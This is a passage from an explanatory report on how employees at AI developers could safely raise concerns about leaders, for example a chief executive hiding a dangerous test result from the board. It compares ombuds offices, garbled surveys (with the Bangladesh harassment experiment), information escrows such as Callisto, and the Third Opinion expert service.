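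Rowe calls this a generic approach because it deals with an issue without naming anyone. It worked partly because many laboratories had the same problem, so nobody could tell who had complained, and partly because the department head had authority over the secretary's boss. But a concern about a chief executive may involve a single decision that few people know about, and only the board has authority over the chief executive.

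### A visit about a chief executive

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published policies do not include an ombuds office, although Anthropic lets staff ask informally whether something might breach its scaling policy. *A Right to Warn*, which was signed by AI employees, calls for anonymous reporting to several bodies, which is different from an ombuds office. Suppose the engineer in the earlier example works for a developer that has an ombuds. She has discovered that the chief executive kept a dangerous test result from the board before the company released the model.

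The ombuds begins by explaining what the office can keep secret. The engineer then describes what she saw. The ombuds asks questions and explains the relevant rules, but makes no attempt to establish whether the chief executive is guilty. They go through her options together, drawing on the kinds that Rowe, Hedeen and Schneider (2020), in *What Do Organizational Ombuds Do?*, and Rowe and MacAllister describe:

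- The engineer could raise the matter with the chief executive herself, and the ombuds could help her rehearse. This would warn him.
- She could write a detailed anonymous letter, although the details might reveal who wrote it.
- She could make a formal report inside the company or to a regulator. The ombuds can explain how, but does not give legal advice.
- She could let the ombuds speak to someone with the power to act, either about her case or in general terms.

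If she chooses a general warning, the ombuds could take it to the independent director who chairs the board. The International Ombuds Association's *IOA Best Practices* (2009) recommends that an ombuds passing on an allegation leave out names, dates and events, and stress that the ombuds has not confirmed it. The ombuds might therefore tell the chair only that directors may not be seeing every result from tests of dangerous capabilities. The association also considers it wrong to punish anyone on the basis of such a warning, so the chair would need other evidence before disciplining anyone.

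Rowe found a way to get such evidence at MIT. The university's safety and audit staff already made unannounced checks, so she could ask them to include a particular building without revealing that anyone had complained. Sometimes they found the problem she had heard about, sometimes a different one, and sometimes nothing.

An AI developer's board could have an auditor compare test records with board papers every quarter. If the company ran 50 tests and the auditor checked ten at random, the auditor would have a 20% chance of checking the one the chief executive hid. If the ombuds suggested choosing all ten from the 12 tests of biological risks, including the hidden one, the chance would rise to 83%. The chief executive would see only a routine audit with a particular focus. But if the board had never ordered an audit before, he would infer from the first one that someone had reported a concern.

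Rowe acknowledges that a generic approach sometimes fails because managers ignore it or lack the resources to act. She thinks it works best when the behaviour is illegal, breaks a policy, or is something reasonable people would expect a policy to cover. It is less suitable for disputes about judgment, such as whether a test was thorough enough.

The ombuds may also have to decide whether a risk is serious and imminent enough to break confidentiality. The model might help someone kill thousands of people, which is certainly serious harm, but it is harder to say whether the harm is imminent. The association advises ombuds to interpret this exception to confidentiality as narrowly as possible, for example as covering an imminent risk to human life, and recommends that each office's charter specify which events qualify. A charter written for a university would probably not cover an AI model,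 and an engineer who cannot tell whether her concern qualifies may decide not to visit the ombuds.

Ombuds also report periodically to senior leaders on the problems they hear about, and can recommend changes. An ombuds might tell the board that seven people complained about withheld information this year, up from two last year. These reports are less useful for a concern that only a few people could have raised. If the office mentions a problem only when at least five visitors have raised it, a problem only four people know about will never appear.

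### Who uses the offices

Universities publish some figures on ombuds use. MIT's two ombuds saw about 800 visitors in a year, according to The Tech's *Mary Rowe retiring from role as ombudsman* (2014). Montgomery College's *Third Annual Report* (2016) records 115 employee visitors in a year. The share of staff who visit would be more informative than the number, since 115 visitors would be just under 6% of a staff of 2,000 but about 1% of a staff of 10,000.

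Other offices count concerns instead of people. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Ombuds Annual Report 2019* lists 1,590 concerns for that year, and its *Ombuds Annual Report 2020* lists 1,252 for the next. The 21% fall might mean that fewer people came or each visitor raised fewer concerns. In both years, slightly more than half of the concerns were about relationships between supervisors and the people they supervised. This category includes managers' problems with their staff, so it doesn't show how many people came with a concern about a boss, let alone about the head of the institution.

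Rowe and MacAllister write that senior managers are often disproportionately heavy users of ombuds offices. If so, these offices may reach people like Murati. An ombuds could have privately discussed her options with her before she gave Altman her feedback. But OpenAI's directors later needed someone to test the allegations, and an ombuds could not have done that.

### How good the evidence is

Most of the evidence comes from ombuds themselves. In 2020 Rowe, Hedeen and Schneider described their discussions with ombuds and the association's anonymous surveys of them as the best source on what ombuds do. MIT Sloan reported that in one such survey, three-quarters of ombuds said a visitor had given them permission to pass information on. The survey counted ombuds rather than visits, so it does not show how often the information reached a manager or changed anything.

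*A Reappraisal* (Houk, Rowe and colleagues, 2016), the largest review of US federal ombuds, drew on surveys, interviews and case studies. It was prepared for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to how agencies work. The conference summarised the findings in *The Use of Ombuds in Federal Agencies* (2016). Ombuds who mainly served an agency's own staff were more likely than those who served the public to report giving people a safe way to discuss unsafe or illegal behaviour. This finding is relevant to concerns about leaders, but it is based on the ombuds' own views of what they had achieved.

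Rowe also cites anecdotal evidence that ombuds often receive more serious cases than hotlines do. This would be hard to test at present. *Assessing—and Possibly Keeping Data or Private Notes about—the Most Serious Cases* (Rowe, Hedeen and colleagues, 2026) notes that "most serious case" has no generally accepted definition and suggests that each ombuds define it to suit their own organisation.

No controlled study seems to have tested whether opening an ombuds office helps uncover more wrongdoing. An organisation with many sites could run such a study by opening offices at a random half of them first, then comparing how many serious problems reached someone able to act at sites with and without an office.

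Such a study matters because an ombuds office can attract people who would otherwise report formally. In an invented example, 100 employees each know of a different serious problem. Without an ombuds office, 20 of them report formally and 80 stay silent. When an office opens, 10 of the 20 go there instead, along with 30 of the 80 who would have stayed silent.

| | No ombuds | Ombuds passes on 10% of concerns | Ombuds passes on 50% of concerns |
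|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reports | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Visits to the ombuds | – | 40 | 40 |
| Problems that reach someone able to act | 20 | 14 | 30 |

The office has 40 visitors in both cases, so its annual report would show the same level of use. It helps only if more than a quarter of its visitors' concerns reach someone able to act. To find out whether an office helps, an outside evaluator would have to ask visitors what they would have done without it and what happened after their visit. An ombuds cannot easily say what visitors would have done otherwise.

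### Why a visit may not count as a report

Telling certain people about a problem can legally count as telling the organisation, which lawyers call giving it notice. If a manager responsible for harassment complaints hears of one, a court may decide that the employer knew about it and had to respond. Ombuds avoid this role. The American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* (2026) contains a model law under which an ombuds could not receive notice for the organisation unless another law expressly required it.

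This arrangement protects visitors, because an employer that received notice through an ombuds would have a reason to demand names and details. It also benefits the employer. The American Bar Association argues that leaders could be confident that they would not be liable for what people tell the ombuds. If the engineer's concern goes no further than the ombuds, the company can later say truthfully that nobody notified it.

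Near and Miceli counted reports to an internal ombudsman as whistleblowing, but California's SB 53 may not protect them. An ombuds is probably not among the recipients the law lists, because an ombuds has no authority over staff and no power to investigate or correct a problem. An employee who wants the law's protection would need to report separately to a listed recipient.

An employee who tries informal options first may miss a legal deadline, such as the usual 180 days for filing a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. The International Ombuds Association tells ombuds to remind visitors of such deadlines.

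Confidentiality can also leave her without a witness in a retaliation case. The ombuds might be able to confirm that a warning reached the chair on a certain day, but under the association's standards, using the office counts as agreeing not to call the ombuds to testify. If the office follows the association's advice, the ombuds will also have destroyed any notes that identify her.

An ombuds can deliberately put the organisation on notice by giving specific information to an appropriate person. The association calls this unusual and recommends that each office have a written procedure for it. Only what the ombuds tells that person counts as notice, so the original conversation stays confidential.

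### Confidentiality in court

An ombuds can promise to resist a demand for names, but a court may order the ombuds to disclose them. Ombuds in the United States often claim a privilege, a legal right to withhold evidence, like the one that covers conversations with a lawyer. Courts that apply the usual test ask whether the relationship depends on confidentiality, whether society values it, and whether disclosure would do more harm than good in the case at hand. Some US courts have protected ombuds from having to testify, but in *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas* (1997) a federal appeals court refused to recognise an ombuds privilege.

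The American Bar Association notes that anyone claiming the privilege must produce evidence and persuade a court on the facts of each case. The scarcity of good research on ombuds therefore weakens the legal case for the privilege. An ombuds who receives a subpoena, a court's order to give evidence, must either break a promise to a visitor or risk punishment for contempt of court. The International Ombuds Association reported in 2026 that litigants and courts were increasingly asking ombuds for confidential information.

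Under the International Ombuds Association's current standards, as described in *Navigating the Revised IOA Standards of Practice*, ombuds must oppose disclosure in outside proceedings unless a court or regulator decides that it is needed to prevent a "manifest injustice" or that the reasons for it clearly outweigh confidentiality. An honest ombuds would have to explain these exceptions to the engineer at the start.

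The model law would give ombuds in private organisations firmer protection. They could not be made to disclose confidential information unless one of four exceptions applied, such as an imminent risk of serious harm. The American Bar Association adopted the model law in February 2026, but it has no legal force until a state enacts it. The two associations have since formed a task force to plan how to lobby states.

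### How an office can fail

Rowe and MacAllister warn that some companies give the title "ombudsman" to compliance officers who serve as a formal reporting channel and cannot promise near-complete confidentiality. An employee who doesn't know this might reveal her name to the department she was trying to avoid.

A genuine ombuds office can still receive complaints for years without any effect, as Wells Fargo's ethics line did, and it has even less power than an ethics line to force a response. People may leave feeling better, but the leader they complained about can ignore the office's recommendations and cite its existence as proof that he welcomes criticism. Because visits are confidential, neither the board nor the public can check how many people complained about him.

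Leaders can also put pressure on the ombuds. In a survey on workplace bullying published in the International Ombuds Association's journal, ombuds said their greatest challenge was hostility from people who had maintained abusive workplaces. Fred Wright wrote in the same journal that the role is "both more vital and more vulnerable than ever" (International Ombuds Association (2026)).

An employer that closes an ombuds office after a dispute can blame the budget, so it is hard to know how often disputes lead to closures. A leader who dislikes an ombuds could also let the office lapse without a formal decision by not replacing the ombuds when they leave.

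### Terms of appointment

The main defence is to settle the ombuds's terms before any dispute begins. The table below combines recommendations from the International Ombuds Association's 2009 guide and the Administrative Conference.

| What a threatened leader could do | Term meant to prevent it |
|---|---|
| Dismiss the ombuds | A fixed, renewable term, or removal only for neglect, misconduct or medical incapacity, after a fair process |
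| Cut the office's budget | Protection against cuts by anyone who may be the subject of a complaint, and a published budget |
| Search for visitors' names | Separate computer systems, private phone records and regular destruction of notes |
| Use the company's lawyers against the ombuds | Outside lawyers whom the company pays but the ombuds chooses when to consult |
| Stop a warning from going further | Direct access to the board |

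These terms have gaps when the complaint is about the chief executive. The association offers a renewable term as an alternative to protection from dismissal, but an ombuds who wants a second term has a reason not to offend whoever decides on renewal. A single long term, or having independent directors decide on renewal, would remove that reason. The association also suggests that committees representing different groups of staff help select and evaluate the ombuds and set the office's funding.

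The reporting line can also be a problem when a concern is about the chief executive. The association accepts either the board or the chief executive as the "highest level" to which an ombuds reports, and MIT's ombuds reported to its president. The model law requires only that the ombuds report to senior leadership at the level needed to ensure independence, without mentioning a board. If a company followed this rule literally, its ombuds could end up telling the chief executive, in general terms, that someone had complained about withheld test results.

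The model law's commentary is inconsistent about lawyers. It tells an ombuds to consult the organisation's general counsel, and provides for separate lawyers if both agree that their interests differ. The general counsel, who normally answers to the chief executive, might not agree. But the commentary also says that the ombuds must be free to decide alone whether to seek outside counsel, and must have their own money for a legal dispute with the organisation. A charter could resolve this by adopting only the second rule.

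## Reports that cannot be traced to one person: garbled surveys and escrows

An ombuds office protects visitors only while the ombuds keeps their names secret, and confidential hotlines have the same weakness. Garbled surveys and escrows are meant to protect reporters in other ways. In a garbled survey, software adds false complaints at random, so a leaked complaint does not prove that anyone complained. An escrow keeps a report unread until somebody else reports the same person.

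### How garbling works

Suppose a company asks all its staff whether, in the past year, a senior leader has told them to withhold a safety result. Software records every "yes" but changes a fixed share g of the "no" answers to "yes", and the company tells everyone this beforehand. If the answers leak, an employee with a recorded "yes" can say that she answered "no" and the software changed it.

The company can still estimate how many people complained. If a share p of staff answer "yes", the recorded share y consists of those people plus a share g of everyone else:

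y = p + g(1 − p)

Rearranging this gives the estimate:

p = (y − g) / (1 − g)

If g is 20% and the survey records a "yes" for 28% of staff, then p = (0.28 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 10%. Of every 100 employees, ten complained and the software changed 18 of the other 90 answers from "no" to "yes". Ten of the 28 recorded complaints are therefore real, so each recorded complaint has a 36% chance of being real.

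Garbling protects people better when genuine complaints are rare. If only 2% of staff complained, a recorded "yes" would have about a 9% chance of being real. It protects them less when g is small. With 10% of staff complaining and g at 1%, the chance would be 92%.

These figures assume that whoever reads the leaked answers has no other information. If a chief executive already thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular engineer complained, a recorded "yes" at g = 20% raises that estimate to 83%. An engineer who was one of three people to know about a hidden test therefore gets much less protection than the average employee.

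Older methods have respondents add the noise. In a design from 1965, they roll a die in private, answer "yes" if it lands on one or two, and otherwise tell the truth. But frightened people often answer "no" whatever the die shows, and a manager could tell staff to do so. If they do, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. When software adds the noise, respondents cannot switch it off, so economists call this method "hard garbling."

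### Eight people under one executive

Garbling works well for a whole company but badly for a small group. Suppose eight people work for one executive, and the software changes each "no" to "yes" with a 20% probability. If none of the eight has a complaint, the survey will still record three or more complaints about 20% of the time. If one of them has a genuine complaint, this happens about 42% of the time. Three or more recorded complaints are only about twice as likely with one real complaint as with none, so they are far too weak as evidence to justify punishing the executive.

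The organisers can reduce the noise by fixing the number of answers that the software overwrites. In "blocked" garbling, the software picks two of every ten people in advance and records "yes" for them whatever they say. In a survey of 1,000 people with a true rate of 10%, this cuts the standard error that garbling adds to the estimate from about 1.5 percentage points to 0.5.

Blocked garbling could detect a concern that very few people share. If two of 400 employees know about a hidden test, independent garbling would almost certainly miss them, because it produces about 80 false complaints, give or take eight. Blocked garbling would produce exactly 80, so if both employees answered "yes", the total would exceed 80 about 96% of the time. The board would then know that someone had complained, but not who or about which test. However, one employee who misread the question could produce the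 same result.

The extra precision makes people easier to identify. If a group of ten has three recorded complaints and the software added only two, the executive knows that at least one of those three people actually complained. Independent garbling is safer where a leak is a serious danger.

### Why a leader would have to punish the innocent

The theory behind garbling covers both how people report and what happens afterwards. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models someone who wants to stop misconduct, someone who may commit it, and a witness. At an AI developer, these could be the board, the chief executive and an employee. The chief executive would threaten to punish the employee if the board ever intervened.

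If the board orders an audit only when the employee complains, the chief executive can infer from an audit that she has complained. He can therefore threaten to retaliate against her only if there is an audit, and he never has to carry out the threat if she stays silent. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, a later version of the theory, concludes that a board that responds too readily to reports will stop receiving them. The board therefore has to order some audits when nobody has complained, and sometimes not act on a complaint.

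Suppose audits happen in 60% of the quarters when the employee complains and in 20% of the others. A chief executive who punishes her after every audit will also punish her in 20% of the quarters when she said nothing. Complaining then raises her chance of punishment by 40 percentage points, compared with 100 if an audit followed every complaint and never happened otherwise. The threat therefore deters her less, and carrying it out makes him lose staff who had not complained.

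Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest first getting people to complain, then increasing enforcement without making each intervention stronger evidence that someone complained. The board could begin by auditing 6% of quarters with a complaint and 2% of those without, then raise the rates to 60% and 20%. At both stages, an audit is three times as likely after a complaint.

Their model allows for witnesses who make false reports, but it leaves out some of the ways a chief executive can learn who complained, such as searching email. The board also has to ignore some true complaints, which is hard to defend if the complaint is about a dangerous AI model. The board could avoid this by acting on every serious complaint while running enough routine audits to disguise the response.

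### The experiment in Bangladesh

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested hard garbling at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer with more than 25,000 workers. Outside working hours, interviewers phoned 2,245 workers from 112 teams at two factories and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. About 81% of respondents were women, and over 90% of managers were men.

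The researchers randomly assigned workers to nine versions of the survey, which combined three changes in different ways. The changes were blocked garbling at 20%, having the interviewer build rapport by first chatting about family and hobbies, and not asking for the worker's team or supervisor's name. The table shows the reporting rates in the ordinary survey and each change's effect in percentage points.

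| | Threats | Physical harassment | Sexual harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey | 9.9% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Effect of garbling | +4.5 | +4.4 | +4.8 |
| Effect of building rapport | +1.1 | −0.9 | +1.9 |
| Effect of removing team identifiers | +1.0 | +2.8 | +0.5 |

Garbling raised reports of threats by 45%, physical harassment by 290% and sexual harassment by 271%. These were the only clearly significant effects, although the effect of removing team identifiers on reports of physical harassment came close. Garbling raised men's reports of threats by 12 percentage points and women's by about three. Building rapport may have made men more wary, perhaps because all the interviewers were women.

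Interviewers told workers in the garbled version that the system made it safe to report, so this reassurance might explain the increase. But all respondents had already received a strong promise of confidentiality. Interviewers also asked everyone, without garbling, whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. Workers in the garbled version were no more likely to answer "yes" to this sensitive question, which suggests that they understood which answers had extra protection.

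Confusion does not explain the result either. About 9% of workers in the garbled version got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers counted all those workers' answers about harassment as "no", garbling still raised each type of report by 3.6 to 3.8 points.

The researchers had no independent count of harassment, so they had to assume that nobody complained falsely. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to test this assumption in a second trial with 5,377 workers, by asking them about fatal accidents and comparing their answers with newspaper reports. The trial would also compare garbling rates of 1% and 20%. Similar reporting at both rates could mean that workers value any deniability, however slight, or that they don't understand the probabilities. The researchers had already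 replicated the main result in two smaller surveys.

The first experiment also allows a rough estimate of how much harassment the manufacturer's own channels missed. Interviewers asked workers who disclosed harassment in the ungarbled surveys whether they had reported it internally. From their answers, Boudreau and colleagues estimated that the company would have learned of threats against 3.7% of workers, physical harassment of 1.0% and sexual harassment of 1.9%. The true rates, as estimated from the garbled surveys, were 13.5%, 5.7% and 7.7%. The company would therefore have learned about roughly 27% of the workers who had been threatened, 17% of those who had been physically harassed and 24% of those who had been sexually harassed.

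Even these capture rates may be too high, because some victims probably stayed silent in the garbled survey as well. The rates also concern line supervisors, who are several ranks below the managing director.

A garbled survey can reveal a problem but cannot establish who caused it. According to VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), a company could respond to recorded complaints by sending a manager for training or reviewing him more thoroughly, but would need a separate investigation before dismissing him. An AI developer's board could likewise use such a survey to decide when to look more closely at what the chief executive has told it.

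### Escrows and the fear of going first

An escrow is more useful when the recipient needs a full account of what happened. Ayres and Unkovic, in *Information Escrows* (2012), proposed giving allegations to a trusted intermediary, who forwards them only under conditions set in advance. A victim of sexual harassment, for example, could ask the intermediary to lodge her complaint only if another arrived about the same person.

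This is meant to solve the first-mover problem. Several people may each be willing to report a leader if others do, but the first has no support and may suffer retaliation before anyone else comes forward. The engineer in the earlier example, without company shares, estimated that reporting the chief executive alone would have a 10% chance of success and a 50% chance of leading to punishment. Suppose a second report would change these to 50% and 30%.

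If she reports openly and first, she needs to be about 55% sure that someone will follow. If she uses an escrow that never leaks, she loses only the effort of filing unless someone else files too, so a 9% chance of a second report is enough. With $1.5 million of unvested shares, she would not use even the escrow, because a match would still carry an expected loss of $540,000 against an expected gain of $200,000.

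Escrows may also fail if staff don't expect anyone else to report, distrust whoever holds the reports, or want an immediate investigation. Boudreau, Chassang and González-Torres (2025), in *Demand for Voice & Remedy Among Bangladeshi Garment Workers*, knew of no well-identified evidence on whether escrows worked. They were running a trial with a helpline for these workers, and by February 2025 had trained staff at 167 factories. Of these, 62 had no escrow, 52 had one that counted reports about the same manager, and 53 had one that counted reports of the same problem on the same factory floor.

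The two designs were meant to show whether people stay silent because they fear the manager or because they fear for their own reputation. G²LM|LIC's *Whistleblowing and Worker Wellbeing* describes the research as complete but does not give the findings. The preliminary results covered only the training, which raised calls about less urgent problems by 44% but did not raise calls about urgent ones, including physical and sexual harassment. Before the study, the average factory produced one urgent call about every six years. If reports stay that rare, an escrow that needs two reports about the same manager will rarely release any.

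### Callisto

Callisto runs an escrow for survivors of sexual assault at US universities. A survivor can write a private, time-stamped record of an assault and can separately identify the offender in an encrypted matching system. If two survivors name the same offender, a confidential advocate contacts each of them, and they decide what to do. In Ayres and Unkovic's example, by contrast, the complaints go to the authorities automatically after a match.

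An earlier version also let students send their records directly to their university. In the 2018–19 academic year, its website had 3,528 visitors, who created 280 records, according to the New York Health Foundation. Survivors reported more than 30 cases directly to the university officials responsible for such complaints. The foundation also says 87 records "were submitted into a match", which could mean 87 matches or only 87 entries in the matching system.

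Callisto reports that 15% of entries in its matching system produced a match during a two-year pilot of the current version. Some matches involved more than two survivors, and some linked survivors at different universities, who probably would not have found each other otherwise. The figures do not cover what happened to the people named in the entries.

Low uptake could explain most of the missing matches. In its third-year report, Callisto said repeat offenders commit 90% of college assaults and average six each. If every offender had six victims, a 15% match rate would mean only about 3% of victims were using the system. If 20% used it, about two-thirds of entries would match another. So an escrow can look ineffective in its early years mainly because few people know about it. Callisto has since opened its system to anyone with an active US university email address, which may produce more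 matches.

### The lone report that nobody reads

Raising an escrow's threshold ensures that more people have reported before anyone reads the reports, but it also makes it less likely that the reports will be read at all. Suppose an employee reports a hidden test to the escrow, and each other person who knows about the test has a 30% chance of reporting it too.

| Others who know | Chance of release if two reports are needed | Chance of release if three are needed |
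|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |
| 3 | 66% | 22% |
| 10 | 97% | 85% |

An escrow that releases reports only after three people have filed works fairly well for a leader who bullies many people. But if only two people know about a test result, the escrow will never release their reports. A person who has filed may also believe that she has done her duty, and so never tell a regulator.

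Boudreau and colleagues concluded that a rule requiring several victims would miss most cases. In teams with at least one complaint in the garbled survey, the chance of a second complaint of the same type was 17% for threats, 14% for physical harassment and 8% for sexual harassment.

This probably overstates the problem for escrows, because the estimates used only about seven workers from each team, and teams averaged about 53 eligible workers. If 7.7% of all 53 had experienced sexual harassment, a typical team with two supervisors would have had about four victims, or two per supervisor. An escrow open to the whole team could have found matches that the survey missed.

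The number of matches also depends on what counts as the same complaint. In an earlier version of the analysis, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2022) found a second complaint in 57% of affected teams when they counted any type of harassment, but in 13.5% when they counted only physical harassment. An AI developer's escrow could find more matches by matching all reports about one leader, whatever the subject, but a complaint that the chief executive shouts at people does little to corroborate a complaint that he hid a test.

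To make a lone report less likely to disappear, the intermediary could ask the employee after 30 days without a match whether to release it to an independent director, keep holding it or delete it. An employee who believes that a released model is dangerous should not use an escrow, because people may come to harm while she waits for a second report.

### How people could abuse an escrow

Two employees who want to remove a rival can agree to file matching false reports, as they could in Vanderbilt's system for reports about doctors. Time-stamped records help a little, since two detailed accounts written months apart are harder to coordinate than two written on the same afternoon. A match should therefore start an investigation, and the investigator should question each person who reported separately.

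The accused could also abuse the system. A chief executive might ask a loyal assistant to file a false complaint about him, wait for a match and learn who else had filed one. This would work if the escrow immediately introduced matched reporters to each other. Having an advocate speak to each person first, as Callisto does, makes it harder. Someone outside the company should also hold the reports, so that the chief executive cannot order an employee to open them.

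Requiring several reports before punishing someone may also change how offenders behave. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020), a preliminary theoretical paper, models a system that pools accusations to decide whether someone committed at least one offence and, if so, punishes them severely. In the model, witnesses' reports can become almost uninformative and offences frequent. A leader who knows that two reports would end his career has a reason to ensure that no decision has two unhappy witnesses. This supports setting a lower threshold for a mild first step, such as an audit.

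### Finding the author from other clues

Neither method hides what an employee writes or the traces she leaves on company systems. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026), a review of employee monitoring, lists ways employers watch their staff, including monitoring email and phone calls, analysing computer logs, and using software that looks for unusual behaviour. Monitoring can also cover personal phones connected to company systems. AI developers have good reasons to do some of this, since someone may try to steal their models, but a chief executive could use the same records to look for a whistleblower.

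Suppose a report at a company with 2,000 staff describes a test that only 40 people could access. Logs show that ten of them opened the results that week, and three of those ten attended a meeting that the report mentions. Together, these clues reduce the number of suspects from 2,000 to three. The executive could then compare the report's wording with messages those three people had written, which is much easier than matching a writing style among 2,000 people.

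The author could ask a language model to rewrite the report in a neutral style. But if she used her employer's model at work, the company might have a record of the draft, so she would be safer using a personal device away from the company network. Leaving out the meeting would also protect her, but would make the report harder to investigate.

Garbled surveys are less vulnerable to this kind of search. If everyone has to answer the same yes-or-no questions, opening the survey reveals nothing about an employee, and there is no text to analyse. By contrast, only people with something to report have much reason to visit an escrow or an ordinary anonymous hotline.

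### Third Opinion

An employee may want to know whether something is dangerous before she reports anyone. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) runs a service called Third Opinion for insiders at AI companies in this position. They can ask independent experts questions anonymously through a secure platform, without revealing confidential information. AIWI says it chooses the experts together with the insider.

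The engineer could ask, for example, whether a certain kind of test result would normally stop a release. An expert might explain that the result is a common false alarm, which would save her from accusing the chief executive over a misunderstanding. If the expert thought the result was serious, the engineer would be more confident in her judgment when she approached a director or regulator. The service therefore helps at the first stage of whistleblowing, when someone is deciding whether anything is wrong.

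Experts can judge only what she tells them, and a question vague enough to protect company secrets may be too vague to answer well. A precise question could reveal which company she works for, since only a few developers run some kinds of test. The board would also still not know about her concern, so she would have to report it to someone who could act on it. She would need to be especially careful if her company restricts contact with outside safety organisations, because it might treat even a careful question as a leak.
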